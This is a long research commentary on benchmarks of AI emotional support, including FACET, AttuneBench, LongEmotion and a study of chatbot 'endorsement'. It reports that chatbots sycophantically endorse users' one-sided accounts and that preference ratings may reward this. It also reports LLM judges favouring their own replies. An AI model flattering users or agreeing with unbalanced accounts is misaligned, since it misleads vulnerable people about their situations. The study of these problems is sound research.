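The chatbot's claim that Clare clearly doesn't value Nina is an example of "Endorse", which *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) defines as agreeing with a person's view of what happened or who is to blame. The paper distinguishes this from "Soothe", comforting the person, and "Reframe", offering another way to see the situation.

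They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half venting and half asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies on nine behaviours, which a factor analysis sorted into the three groups. Endorse and Soothe had a correlation of only 0.04, so how comforting a reply is barely predicts whether it also takes the person's side on the facts.

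The instructions changed the replies as follows, in standard deviations from the replies with no instruction:

| | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

These shifts are small, but they show that the same model can comfort people more while endorsing their views less. How much it endorses therefore depends partly on its default behaviour. The model also endorsed people's views more when they were venting than when they were asking for advice. Venting posts contained more all-or-nothing language, so the model may have agreed most readily with the least balanced accounts.

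Chi and colleagues then tested whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. Each of 94 American adults read one post with its three replies, marked which of the nine behaviours they saw and rated how helpful each reply was. About three people rated each reply. Two annotators with clinical training separately marked 60 of the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if both marked it.

The lay readers, by majority vote, caught only 18 of the 30 endorsing behaviours that both experts had found (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%). When there was no endorsement, they correctly marked it absent 86% of the time. They also caught 86% of the cases of soothing. They rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

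The experts' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.80 for soothing, so their judgments are not a firm standard for endorsement. But both experts spotted all 30 cases, so these are probably the clearer ones, and missing 40% of them is a substantial failure. The confidence interval should perhaps be wider, because one reply can contain several endorsing behaviours, so the 30 cases are not fully independent.

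The equal helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence. Friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.31 standard deviations in endorsement, so even readers who disliked endorsement might have rated them similarly on average. A better test would compare ratings of replies that endorse strongly and replies that don't endorse at all.

Even so, the study gives a good reason not to rely on user preference alone. Nina can tell whether a reply comforted her, but she is unlikely to notice that it treated her guess about Clare as a fact, because she already believes the guess. She also rates the reply straight away, before she has lost touch with Clare. Training a model on ratings like hers would not discourage it from endorsing such guesses.

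Ratings based on users' preferences may encourage sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters and agrees with the user. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, research has found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, although talking to these chatbots may make people's attitudes more extreme and leave them less willing to help others. Preference still matters, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's replies will probably stop using it, and an outsider may not know what kind of support that person wanted.

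Endorsement isn't always harmful. Someone whose manager bullies them may need to hear that the manager is in the wrong, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. They did not follow anyone up, so their results show that readers can miss a behaviour that might do harm, but not how often that behaviour causes harm.

### What longer conversations change

Almost all of this evidence concerns single replies, but a template that works well once may become tiresome by the fourth message. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tactic used in one message reappears in the next. They analysed 322 real conversations in which people sought support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and 50 conversations between people. The models repeated a tactic 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

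Some repetition is inevitable for a model that gives advice in most of its messages. But having just used a tactic also made the models much more likely to use it again, while it made little difference for people. Users were somewhat less willing to talk again to a model that repeated itself more (correlation −0.29). A standard measure of similarity in meaning did not detect this repetition, since people and models scored almost the same on it.

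These models are old, and training can reduce the habit of repeating tactics. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for changing tactics as well as for empathy. Repetition fell by 26% in the larger model, and empathy scores from an LLM judge rose by an average of 25% across the two.

Long conversations also test whether a model keeps track of what it has read. *LongEmotion* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six tasks, most with long inputs. In one, a model classifies the emotion in a short passage hidden in about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly unrelated text. In another, it continues a long counselling conversation, and GPT-4o scores its replies on criteria from five schools of therapy.

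| Model | Emotion classified correctly | Counselling reply (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 4.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.3% | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 4.00 |

GPT-4o is better than Llama 3.1 8B at classifying emotions but worse at counselling, although without margins of error this is only suggestive. Across all eight models, the two scores correlate at about 0.86, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.97. Without GPT-5, the correlation falls to about 0.58, with an interval that includes zero. These figures favour the view that recognition and interaction vary together across models. However, finding a passage in a long text is also a general skill, so what the two tasks share may have little to do with emotion.

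The counselling score is open to question. Liu and colleagues read GPT-5's replies and concluded that it mostly used its knowledge of psychology to give advice and showed little real empathy. A model can apparently score 4.67 out of 5 by using the methods of therapy without seeming to care about the client. The evidence that GPT-4o is a reliable judge is also weak. Its scores correlated at 0.934 with those of human experts, but the reported p-value of 0.066 implies that there were only four pairs of scores, and these rated the quality of the test conversations rather than the models' replies.

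In another task, GPT-5's summary of a case report mentioned slapping, which was not in the original. A mistake like that in a conversation could undo much of the good done by warm replies, because it would show the person that the model had not followed their story.

Fitting a reply to the person becomes harder to do, and easier to test, when the important facts are months old. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who feels overwhelmed by their sister's engagement, which makes sense only to a listener who remembers that the person had been through a breakup. A model without that memory could write a warm message about the stress of weddings and fail to address the breakup. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) adds repeated setbacks to 1,152 long simulated conversations across 328 situations, and reports large differences between models in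 how well they support people over time.

### Who is better than whom, and at what

The claims that models beat people at empathy and that models respond badly sound contradictory, but they usually rest on different criteria.

| Study | Human replies | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HEART* | short messages by crowdworkers and clinicians | readers' preference | models ahead on average |
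| Bergner and colleagues | short advice from laypeople and professionals | feeling heard, preference | GPT-4o ahead |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | replies to strangers' posts | perceived empathy | models ahead |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | the same, plus Reddit comments | variety of structure | people ahead |
| Zhan and colleagues | conversations between people | change of tactics between messages | people ahead |
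| Chi and colleagues | none | endorsement, and whether readers notice it | readers miss much of it |

Models write warmer replies than people do, and readers prefer them, but people's replies are more varied. Variety is probably necessary for replies to fit the people they are written for, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. None of these studies compares how much models' and people's replies help the person receiving them. A model's reply can therefore be more pleasant to read than a person's and still be formulaic or too quick to agree.

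These comparisons also involve a narrow range of people. The human replies were mostly short texts written by strangers, often for money. None came from an old friend or a therapist who had seen the person for months, either of whom would have an advantage in fitting the reply to the person. Most of the judges were onlookers or people imagining themselves in the situation, so the reported preferences are rarely those of the person in distress.

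A model's instructions also affect how it replies. *HEART* told every model to act as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings and write no more than three sentences. That leaves little room for the lists of solutions that GPT-5 offered in the anniversary example. GPT-5's first place on *HEART* may show how well it can reply when told what kind of reply to give, while the anniversary example may show how it replies by default.

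Some evidence of benefit comes from outside these comparisons. Chi and colleagues cite a two-week randomised trial in which Woebot, an older chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced self-reported symptoms of depression. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a more recent trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, with promising results for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Because both trials tested chatbots built for therapy, they do not show that the replies people like best from a general chatbot help them.

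The interaction ratings in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* come from an LLM judge choosing between replies, so they are closer to measuring preference than benefit to the person. A model that reasons well about emotions but rates poorly on such a test may lack a skill, or it may write replies that the judge likes less.

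## The FACET study and its argument for fragmentation

Lv and colleagues introduced FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test) in May 2026 in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Unlike most tests, it combines questions that have an answer key with written replies, so researchers can use the scores to check whether language models that are good at perception are also good at cognition and interaction. Lv and colleagues think that a model can be good at one of the three and weak at another.

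Lv and colleagues tested nine models released in 2025, each from a different developer. Better models have since replaced them. The research group Epoch AI ranks GPT-5, released in August 2025, only 71st on its index of general capability. The individual scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the argument based on them could apply to any generation.

### How the test works

FACET has 480 items, each in a Chinese and an English version. Psychologists and psychotherapists designed a template for each type of item, for use with a list of 48 everyday situations, from sibling conflict to celebrity worship. OpenAI's o3 model drafted a pilot set, which the experts rewrote. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the nine models in the study, then used 228 rewritten items as examples to generate more than 800 candidates. The experts filtered and revised these into the final set.

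Of the 480 items, 300 have an answer key, with 60 in each of five subtests. The averages below were calculated from the nine models' published scores.

| Subtest | What the model does | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotion (perception) | name the emotion a narrator expresses | 60.3% | 51.4% |
| Hidden emotion (perception) | name the emotion behind the last line of a dialogue | 47.4% | 29.2% |
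| Emotion prediction (cognition) | name the emotion a situation will cause | 48.5% | 43.1% |
| Social adequacy (cognition) | choose the best response to a social dilemma | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Crisis recognition (cognition) | rate the suicide risk in a case description from 1 to 5 | 56.5% | 54.2% |

For the two perception subtests and emotion prediction, the model chooses from 62 emotion labels (33 negative, 15 positive and 14 neutral or complex). In 52 of the 180 items in these three tasks, the person has more than one emotion and the model has to select several labels.

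The other 180 items are messages from people in emotional situations, and the model writes a reply. A judge compares replies on five qualities:

- Emotion matching: the tone suits the person's state. "Stay positive!" is a poor reply to someone whose boyfriend has just cancelled a date she spent a long time planning.
- Empathetic understanding: the reply shows a grasp of this person's situation and avoids stock sympathy.
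- Emotion deepening: the reply helps people explore what they feel. If someone feels "uncomfortable" because a new colleague gets all the praise, an open question about that feeling beats asking whether the work is unfairly divided.
- Emotion regulation: the reply offers a way of coping that fits the problem. For someone paralysed by a decision about their father's risky heart surgery, that could mean working out what to ask the doctor next.
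- Expression naturalness: the reply resembles everyday speech.

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also one of the nine models being rated. For each pair of replies, it must pick the better one on a single quality and grade the margin on a five-step scale from slight to overwhelming. Large wins change a model's rating more than narrow ones.

### The scores and the performance gap

| Model | Answer key, Chinese | Answer key, English | Interaction, Chinese | Interaction, English | ΔZ, Chinese | ΔZ, English |
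|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 | 1,041 | −1.18 | −2.05 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 | −3.11 | −2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 | 1,079 | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 975 | 1,089 | −0.94 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1,054 | 1,164 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 | 1,080 | 1.90 | −0.22 |
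| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 | 1,263 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 996 | 891 | 1.02 | −0.16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 997 | 1,150 | 1.10 | 1.56 |

GPT-5 comes second on the answer-key questions in both languages, but last in Chinese interaction and second to last in English. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores below average on the questions but comes second in Chinese interaction and first in English. Excluding draws, GPT-5 beat Kimi in 11.5% of their direct contests in Chinese and 1.4% in English.

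The ratings do not always match such win rates. GPT-5 trails Doubao by 427 points in Chinese and only 130 in English, even though it won 34.7% of their contests in Chinese and 8.7% in English. One possible reason is that the ratings reflect the margin of each win as well as the result, so a model that loses heavily can fall far behind an opponent it often beats.

To express the mismatch between the two kinds of score, Lv and colleagues use a performance gap, ΔZ, which is a model's standardised interaction rating minus its standardised answer-key score. They report ΔZ for some of the models, and the same formula gives the rest of the values in the table. For GPT-5 in Chinese, the calculation is:

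interaction: (824.90 − 1,043.90) / 121.89 = −1.797

answer key: (63.02 − 55.34) / 5.83 = 1.317

ΔZ = −1.797 − 1.317 = −3.11

GPT-5 is thus 1.8 standard deviations below the nine models' average in interaction and 1.3 above it on the questions.

Lv and colleagues sort the models into three profiles by the sign of ΔZ. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are "cognitive-dominant", with negative gaps in both languages. Kimi and GLM are "interactive-dominant", with positive gaps in both. Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen are "context-dependent" because their gaps differ between languages. They do not place Grok, which would belong with the last three.

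These labels are easy to misread because ΔZ compares a model's two standings with each other, and each standing is relative to the other eight models. GLM counts as interactive-dominant in Chinese even though its interaction rating of 997 is below the average of 1,044, because its answer-key score is even further below average. The label is therefore not evidence that GLM is a good Chinese chatbot for emotional support. Claude is cognitive-dominant in English because it did well on the questions, while its interaction rating was almost exactly average.

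Some of the gaps are also tiny. If Doubao had got about four more of the 300 questions wrong, its English gap of −0.22 would have disappeared, and it would no longer count as changing direction between languages.

Any set of results would fit these profiles, since a model's two gaps must both be negative, both be positive or differ in sign. Sorting models this way describes how they differ, but any evidence that the differences are large or reflect separate abilities has to come from the scores themselves.

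### The argument in four claims

The case for fragmentation depends on four claims:

1. FACET's subtests measure the abilities they are named after.
2. Models that rank highly on some of these abilities do not rank highly on others.
3. This divergence shows that emotional competence is fragmented.
4. Post-training causes the fragmentation by rewarding replies that sound empathetic.

Each claim could be false even if the ones before it are true. For example, models might rank differently on two good tests because of how they reply by default rather than because they lack an ability.

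### Hidden emotions and the list of labels

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, and hidden emotions were hardest in English, where the best score was Gemini's 38.3%. Lv and colleagues call this a "universal performance bottleneck" and suggest that models struggle to infer meaning beyond the literal words.

The labels may contribute just as much to the low English scores. From Chinese to English, the average falls by 18 points on hidden emotions, 9 on apparent emotions and 5 on emotion prediction. It falls by only 2 on crisis recognition and not at all on social adequacy, the two subtests that do not use the list of 62 emotions. The experts selected those labels partly for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, and some are awkward in English. "Grievance", which most models chose for the junior colleague's resentment, usually means a complaint in English.

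Near-synonyms are a problem in either language. The list contains both "irritability" and "annoyance", and both "loneliness" and "desolation", but on items with a single correct emotion, only an exact match counts as correct. As with the Reddit posts that Shu and colleagues used, some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable readings.

The labels can't explain all the results, because hidden emotions are harder to recognise than apparent ones even in Chinese, and scores on them fall twice as much when the scenarios are translated into English. Lv and colleagues translated the scenarios back into Chinese to check that the meaning hadn't changed, but hints that depend on Chinese conventions of politeness could still be harder to recognise in English. The two subtests also use different material, with first-person accounts for apparent emotions and dialogues for hidden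 ones.

FACET has no human baseline. People might find hidden emotions just as hard to identify when choosing among 62 labels, in which case the low scores would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a particular weakness of language models.

Calling the recognition of hidden emotions a "bottleneck" also suggests that poor recognition limits everything that depends on it. Kimi has the lowest English score on hidden emotions, 23.3%, but the highest English interaction rating. Either good replies do not require this kind of recognition, or Kimi recognizes more than its choice of labels shows.

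### Crises and social dilemmas

Crisis recognition separates the models most clearly. In Chinese, scores run from 33.9% for GLM to 77.2% for Gemini, with GPT-5 second at 72.8%. The model has to place each case on a five-level scale:

- Level 1: passive suicidal thoughts.
- Level 2: active suicidal thoughts, with no plan or a vague one.
- Level 3: a plan and the means, but no intention to act.
- Level 4: a plan, the means and the intention to act, but no attempt.
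- Level 5: an attempt, or preparations for one.

One case describes John, a 15-year-old who sobs at night, has written a note asking whether anyone would care if he disappeared, and has a small knife. But his schoolwork has not suffered, and he recently invited classmates to a basketball game. The answer key puts him at level 2. A clinician might reasonably read the note as passive and choose level 1, or want to ask John more before choosing.

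Most of the errors involved levels 2 to 4, and the models tended to overestimate the danger. For example, several gave elevated ratings to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. As published, the scale has no level for a person without suicidal thoughts, so if this user had none, even level 1 would overstate the risk. Scoring is also all or nothing, so a model that rates a level 3 case as level 4 gets the same zero as one that rates it as level 1, although the second mistake could be far more dangerous. The scores measure how often models agree with the experts, but not how safe their judgements are.

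Social adequacy depends just as much on the experts' view of what is right. In one item, you are best man at a friend's wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. You do not know what he and the bride have agreed about their relationship. The bride, also a close friend, asks whether you have noticed anything unusual. The options include telling her the truth, suggesting that she talk to the groom, and advising her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. According to the key, advising her to postpone is best, because it protects her long-term interests without accusing anyone. Many people would prefer to send her to the groom, and some would think a close friend owes her the truth.

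Despite these doubtful items, the subtests probably measure something close to what their names suggest. A model whose answers match those of a panel of psychologists on 77% of crisis cases must be better at assessing risk than one whose answers match on 34%. Small differences are harder to interpret. The Chinese scores on social adequacy range from 59.4% to 70.0%, a difference of about six questions.

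### What the interaction ratings reward

The criteria for interaction favour a particular style. One example, in the instructions for naturalness, concerns someone exhausted by work. The good reply begins "Oh my" and includes the question "Why not take some time off to relax?" The bad reply expresses complete understanding and suggests adjusting the person's schedule and taking breaks. Both give much the same advice and show about the same understanding of the person, so they differ mostly in register.

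The judge also penalizes English replies longer than 300 words. If the winning reply has between 300 and 480 words, the judge reduces its margin by one step. A reply over 480 words must be much better in content to win. The limits in Chinese are 500 and 800 characters. When assessing naturalness, the judge also marks down replies that make more than three suggestions or ask more than two questions.

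Lv and colleagues introduced the length penalty for two good reasons. LLM judges tend to favour long replies, and a distressed person may find a long reply stressful. But the penalty makes a low rating ambiguous, because a model may understand a person well and still lose for writing too much. GPT-5 often offers lists of possible solutions, which would lower its rating under these rules even if every solution was apt.

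The penalty doesn't always decide the outcome, though. The same limits apply to emotion regulation, where GPT-5's English rating of 1,474 is second only to Kimi's 1,602. Its advice was apparently good enough to outweigh any penalty when the judge was looking for advice.

### Gemini as judge and contestant

Before the main study, Lv and colleagues compared seven possible judges with three psychological experts, using 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most closely overall, at 0.665 (1 would be perfect), against 0.641 for Gemini. The researchers preferred Gemini partly because its agreement varied least across the five interaction qualities. Much of that consistency comes from its higher agreement on naturalness, where it reached 0.570 and GPT-5 reached 0.429. On emotion deepening, GPT-5 reached 0.823 and Gemini 0.664.

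The FACET study also chose Gemini as the judge because it penalises replies that are correct but formulaic. This is defensible, because the human experts disliked such replies too and the other judges often missed the problem. But the choice of judge is part of the reason formulaic models rate poorly. A second set of ratings from GPT-5 would show how much the result depends on that choice.

Gemini was also judging its own replies. Lv and colleagues replaced the models' names with neutral ones, but that may not prevent a model from favoring its own replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank from the other seven. All eight showed this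 bias, including two Gemini models (1.24 and 0.68 places), and revealing the names slightly reduced it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), however, found no such favouritism when the material had no recognisable style. Ten models each selected 20 of 200 ready-made elements for a story, and all ten rated the selections. The models no longer favoured their own selections once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. But telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score, whether or not this was true.

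These results suggest that hiding names removes one source of bias but leaves a model's preference for its own way of writing. FACET's replies are full of personal style, so Gemini probably had some advantage. The advantage cannot have been overwhelming, because in English Gemini rated its own replies the worst of all nine models on emotion regulation, at 567.

Gemini's favouritism towards itself would not explain the main result. If Gemini's interaction rating is too high, its true ΔZ is even more negative and the mismatch is larger. GPT-5 would still be near the bottom. A preference for styles that resemble Gemini's could matter more, because it would affect the ranking of all the other models and none of the safeguards would detect it.

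The questions have a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the candidate questions, and o3, which has the same developer as GPT-5, drafted the pilot items. Claude and GPT-5 do better on the questions than in conversation, but authorship is unlikely to be the main reason, because experts revised the items and Gemini, which wrote none of them, has the highest answer-key scores.

### Whether the rankings diverge

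Lv and colleagues do not report the correlation between answer-key scores and interaction ratings, but it can be calculated from their table. It is −0.25 in Chinese (95% confidence interval −0.78 to 0.50) and −0.08 in English (−0.71 to 0.61). The other correlations below are also calculated from the published scores.

These figures are not evidence that models which answer better also reply better. The intervals are wide because they are based on only nine models, and they include both fairly strong positive and strong negative correlations. The expected correlation between two ordinary benchmarks, about 0.58, is just outside the Chinese interval and inside the English one.

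Removing a single model can also change the correlation substantially. Without GPT-5, the correlation is 0.07 in Chinese and 0.08 in English, so the slight negative trend in Chinese comes entirely from that model. Without Qwen, which is weak at everything in English, the English correlation changes from −0.08 to −0.69. These correlations therefore can't settle how strongly the abilities are related.

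The paper does report some correlations, but they don't test whether emotional competence is one ability or several. For example, the gap between a model's Chinese and English scores for empathetic understanding correlates at 0.91 with the gap in its overall interaction scores. This shows which subtests contribute to differences between languages. A high correlation is also likely because the overall score includes the empathetic understanding score.

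Random error is one possible reason for the low correlation between questions and replies. Lv and colleagues do not report the reliability of either score, but it can be roughly estimated by comparing results in the two languages, since the items are translations of each other. Answer-key scores in Chinese and English correlate at 0.87 and interaction ratings at 0.55. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, a perfect relationship between the underlying abilities would produce an observed correlation of about 0.69. Error therefore weakens the observed relationship considerably but would not normally reduce a strong one to zero. Some of the disagreement between languages is also a real difference rather than random error, because a model may write better in one of them.

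A model's ΔZ in Chinese correlates with its ΔZ in English at 0.72 (0.10 to 0.94). This supports Lv and colleagues, because the two would not correlate if ΔZ were mostly noise. In both languages, GPT-5 and Gemini do relatively better on questions, and Kimi and GLM do relatively better in conversation. These differences look fairly stable, though a consistent bias in the judge could also produce them.

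*Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study, gives some support for a weak relationship between the two abilities. It reports that models' scores for understanding emotions correlate highly with their consistency, but much less with how well they generate emotional text. The weaker correlation does not mean that understanding and generation are unrelated.

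The second claim therefore holds in a modest form. Among these nine models, a high answer-key score did not predict a high interaction rating. This may not be true of a larger and more varied group, particularly since all nine were leading models of their time and may have been too similar in ability for a relationship to show.

### Where the break falls

The FACET subtests show a different pattern from the one in the paper's title. The title describes emotional intelligence as fragmented across perception, cognition and interaction, which implies breaks between all three.

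| Scores compared | Correlation, Chinese | Correlation, English |
|---|---|---|
| Perception average and cognition average | 0.93 (0.70 to 0.99) | 0.85 (0.42 to 0.97) |
| Hidden emotion and crisis recognition | 0.94 (0.73 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Social adequacy and crisis recognition | 0.12 (−0.59 to 0.73) | 0.15 (−0.57 to 0.74) |
| Social adequacy and interaction | 0.46 (−0.29 to 0.86) | 0.87 (0.50 to 0.97) |

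The models' perception and cognition scores are closely correlated. They appear more closely related than in the people who took the MSCEIT 2, as expected when both parts depend on reading. Emotion prediction also uses the same list of labels as perception, and general ability may raise both scores. But nothing here suggests that recognising emotions and reasoning about them are separate abilities in the models.

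Hidden emotion belongs to perception and crisis recognition to cognition, yet their relationship is one of the closest in the data. Both require a model to weigh scattered or conflicting clues about someone's state of mind. Crisis recognition and social adequacy both belong to cognition but are almost unrelated.

Social adequacy is related to interaction instead, at least in English. It is the only answer-key subtest in which a model decides how to respond to someone. The split may therefore be between working out a person's state and deciding what to say to them. GPT-5 would then be good at the first and poor at the second, even when it has options to choose from. In English, it does rank second to last on social adequacy, ahead of only Qwen.

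This is a suggestion for future tests, not a finding. Someone picked out these pairs of subtests by looking through the results for patterns. Ten subtests form 45 pairs in each language, and even if none were related, about two pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Social adequacy is also the subtest on which the models differ least. Its English correlation with interaction depends heavily on GPT-5 and Qwen, which score poorly on both. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.58, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.93. The Chinese correlation is weaker than the English one even with all the models included.

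Interaction does not look like a single ability either. Lv and colleagues say that the five qualities are highly consistent and that the best models generally do well on all of them. This is roughly true in Chinese, but in English, emotion regulation and naturalness correlate at only 0.04. GPT-5 is rated last on naturalness (604) and emotion matching (653) but second on emotion regulation. Gemini has the opposite pattern, with a rating of 1,087 on naturalness but last place on regulation.

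GPT-5's overall English rating of 949 is thus a poor summary of how it replies. Someone who wants help thinking through a decision might be better off with GPT-5 than with most of the other models, but someone who wants a sympathetic listener probably would not be. It is also unclear why GPT-5's rating on regulation is 1,474 in English and only 870 in Chinese, even though the messages are translations of each other. The regulation ratings may be unstable, or GPT-5 may give noticeably better advice in English.

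### From different rankings to separate abilities

GPT-5 and Kimi come close to showing a double dissociation. GPT-5 is better on the questions, by 11.2 points in Chinese and 6.9 in English, while Kimi is better in conversation in both languages. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores on 300 questions is roughly 8 points, so only the Chinese difference exceeds it. The true margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions.

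Lv and colleagues did not choose this pair in advance, but the same pattern appears in both languages, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely. Confirmation on new scenarios would be stronger evidence, because the English items are translations of the Chinese ones and the same judge rated all the replies.

If the crossover is real, no single ability determines both scores and always improves them. A model's understanding of a person could still affect how it answers them. FACET uses one set of scenarios for questions about emotions and another for replies, so its results don't show whether a model replies worse to the people it misreads. For example, Lv and colleagues cite GPT-5's reply to the anniversary message as a case of good recognition followed by a formulaic answer, but the evidence for good recognition is GPT-5's score on other items.

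Default behaviour may also explain part of the gap. GPT-5 ranked first on *HEART*, where the instructions asked for short, supportive replies, which suggests that it has more of the skill than its FACET rating indicates. However, the two tests also differ in their languages, scenarios and the models compared. Repeating FACET with an instruction to reply briefly and offer no advice unless asked would show how much of the gap remains.

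Without a human baseline, it is also unclear whether these models are more fragmented than people. If people's answer-key scores on FACET also failed to predict their ratings, the result for language models would look ordinary.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that FACET uses only text, which leaves out faces and voices. They also acknowledge that it consists mostly of single exchanges, so it cannot show how a model builds trust or responds as someone's feelings change. A model that opens with a formulaic reply may recover once the person objects to it.

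### Post-training as the explanation

Lv and colleagues think training on human preferences causes the gap. They suggest that such training may reward a "statistical mimicry of emotional syntax", so that models learn phrases like "I understand how you feel" without learning to connect them to a particular person. They also argue that emotional skills do not grow uniformly with general intelligence or model size.

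Their evidence is a comparison of how the models write. They counted stock openings, stock closings and bullet points, and measured reply length. Models that used more templates and formatting tended to receive lower interaction ratings. Lv and colleagues describe this as users perceiving less warmth, but the ratings came from Gemini, which was instructed to penalise templates and long replies. The relationship is therefore partly a result of the scoring instructions.

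Causes other than post-training could also explain the results. The nine models differ in size, in pretraining text and in how much of that text is Chinese. Kimi and Doubao, which do best in Chinese conversation, both come from Chinese companies and may have been trained on more Chinese conversations before post-training. All nine models had some kind of post-training, so its presence alone cannot explain why Kimi replies well and GPT-5 does not. If post-training is the cause, the companies' methods must differ in some way that matters, and the study does not examine those methods.

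Post-training remains a plausible cause, since a developer that rewards thorough, well-organised help is likely to get a model that responds with lists of solutions. But testing this requires training experiments, not just a comparison of nine finished models.

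## Evidence from real conversations and from other test batteries

FACET uses different scenarios for questions and replies, which could explain part of the mismatch between its two scores. *AttuneBench*, which the companies Pareto and Thoughtful published in May 2026, tests every skill on the same 200 conversations between people and chatbots. The people in those conversations supplied the correct answers.

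### How the test works

Eleven adults in the United States took part. For each conversation, a participant rated their mood, received a random topic such as debt, siblings or breakups, and discussed it with one of eight chatbots for at least five exchanges. Participants did not know which chatbot they were using. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was the chatbot in 119 of the conversations. Afterward, the participant recorded what they had felt and wanted at each turn. The study later tested how well 11 mostly newer models could predict these records from the transcripts.

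In an invented example, Maya writes that her manager has given her project to someone who joined last month, and that she told him it was fine. The chatbot replies with four tips for raising the matter with him. Maya then does four things:

1. She tags her emotions from a list of 20 and rates their strength. She chooses "upset" and "irritable".
2. She answers at least ten yes-or-no questions about the reply, once for what it did and once for what she would have preferred. The reply tried to direct her, which she did not want. It asked no follow-up question, though she would have liked one.
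3. She reads a second attempt by the chatbot, which now has her answers about what she preferred, and writes her own version of the reply.
4. She compares the three replies in pairs. She likes her own best and the original least.

The model under test first reads the conversation up to Maya's message and drafts a reply, which an LLM judge, Mistral Large, grades. The model then sees the chatbot's reply and makes its predictions. Suppose it predicts "upset" and "nervous", describes the reply correctly, and predicts that Maya wanted both the tips and a question. Suppose it also ranks the chatbot's second attempt first, Maya's version second, and the original last.

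| Measure | What earns credit | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels (F1) | exact matches | 0.50 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | also near misses in pleasantness and arousal | above 0.50 |
| Observed behaviour | correct answers about what the reply did | 2 of 2 |
| Preferred behaviour | correct answers about what Maya wanted | 1 of 2 |
| Preferred reply | pairs of replies in the right order | 2 of 3 |
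| Kendall's τ | right pairs minus wrong pairs, divided by all pairs | 0.33 |
| Draft quality | the judge's four grades for the model's own draft | not a prediction |

### A crossover between two kinds of prediction

These are the averages on four of the measures. For preferred replies, guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Preferred reply | Preferred behaviour | Emotion labels (F1) | Draft quality |
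|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.646 | 0.767 | 0.140 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.138 | 0.844 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 0.598 | 0.797 | 0.138 | 0.782 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.560 | 0.802 | 0.136 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.538 | 0.821 | 0.141 | 0.826 |
| Mistral Large | 0.517 | 0.827 | 0.137 | 0.796 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.512 | 0.791 | 0.138 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.133 | 0.813 |
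| GPT-5.4 | 0.470 | 0.799 | 0.138 | 0.807 |
| Grok 4 | 0.461 | 0.779 | 0.135 | 0.795 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.450 | 0.817 | 0.106 | 0.691 |

Opus 4.7 is the best at predicting which reply a participant will prefer and the worst at predicting which behaviours they wanted. Mistral Large, a model from 2024, is the best at predicting behaviours but close to chance on replies. This double dissociation is more reliable than the one between GPT-5 and Kimi on FACET, because both models were tested on the same conversations without an LLM judge. It is also fairly consistent across participants. Mistral Large beat Opus 4.7 on preferred behaviour with all 11 participants, and one of the two Opus models was the best at predicting replies for seven of them.

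However, both tasks involve predicting what somebody wants, so both belong to cognition. The crossover does not separate understanding people from replying to them.

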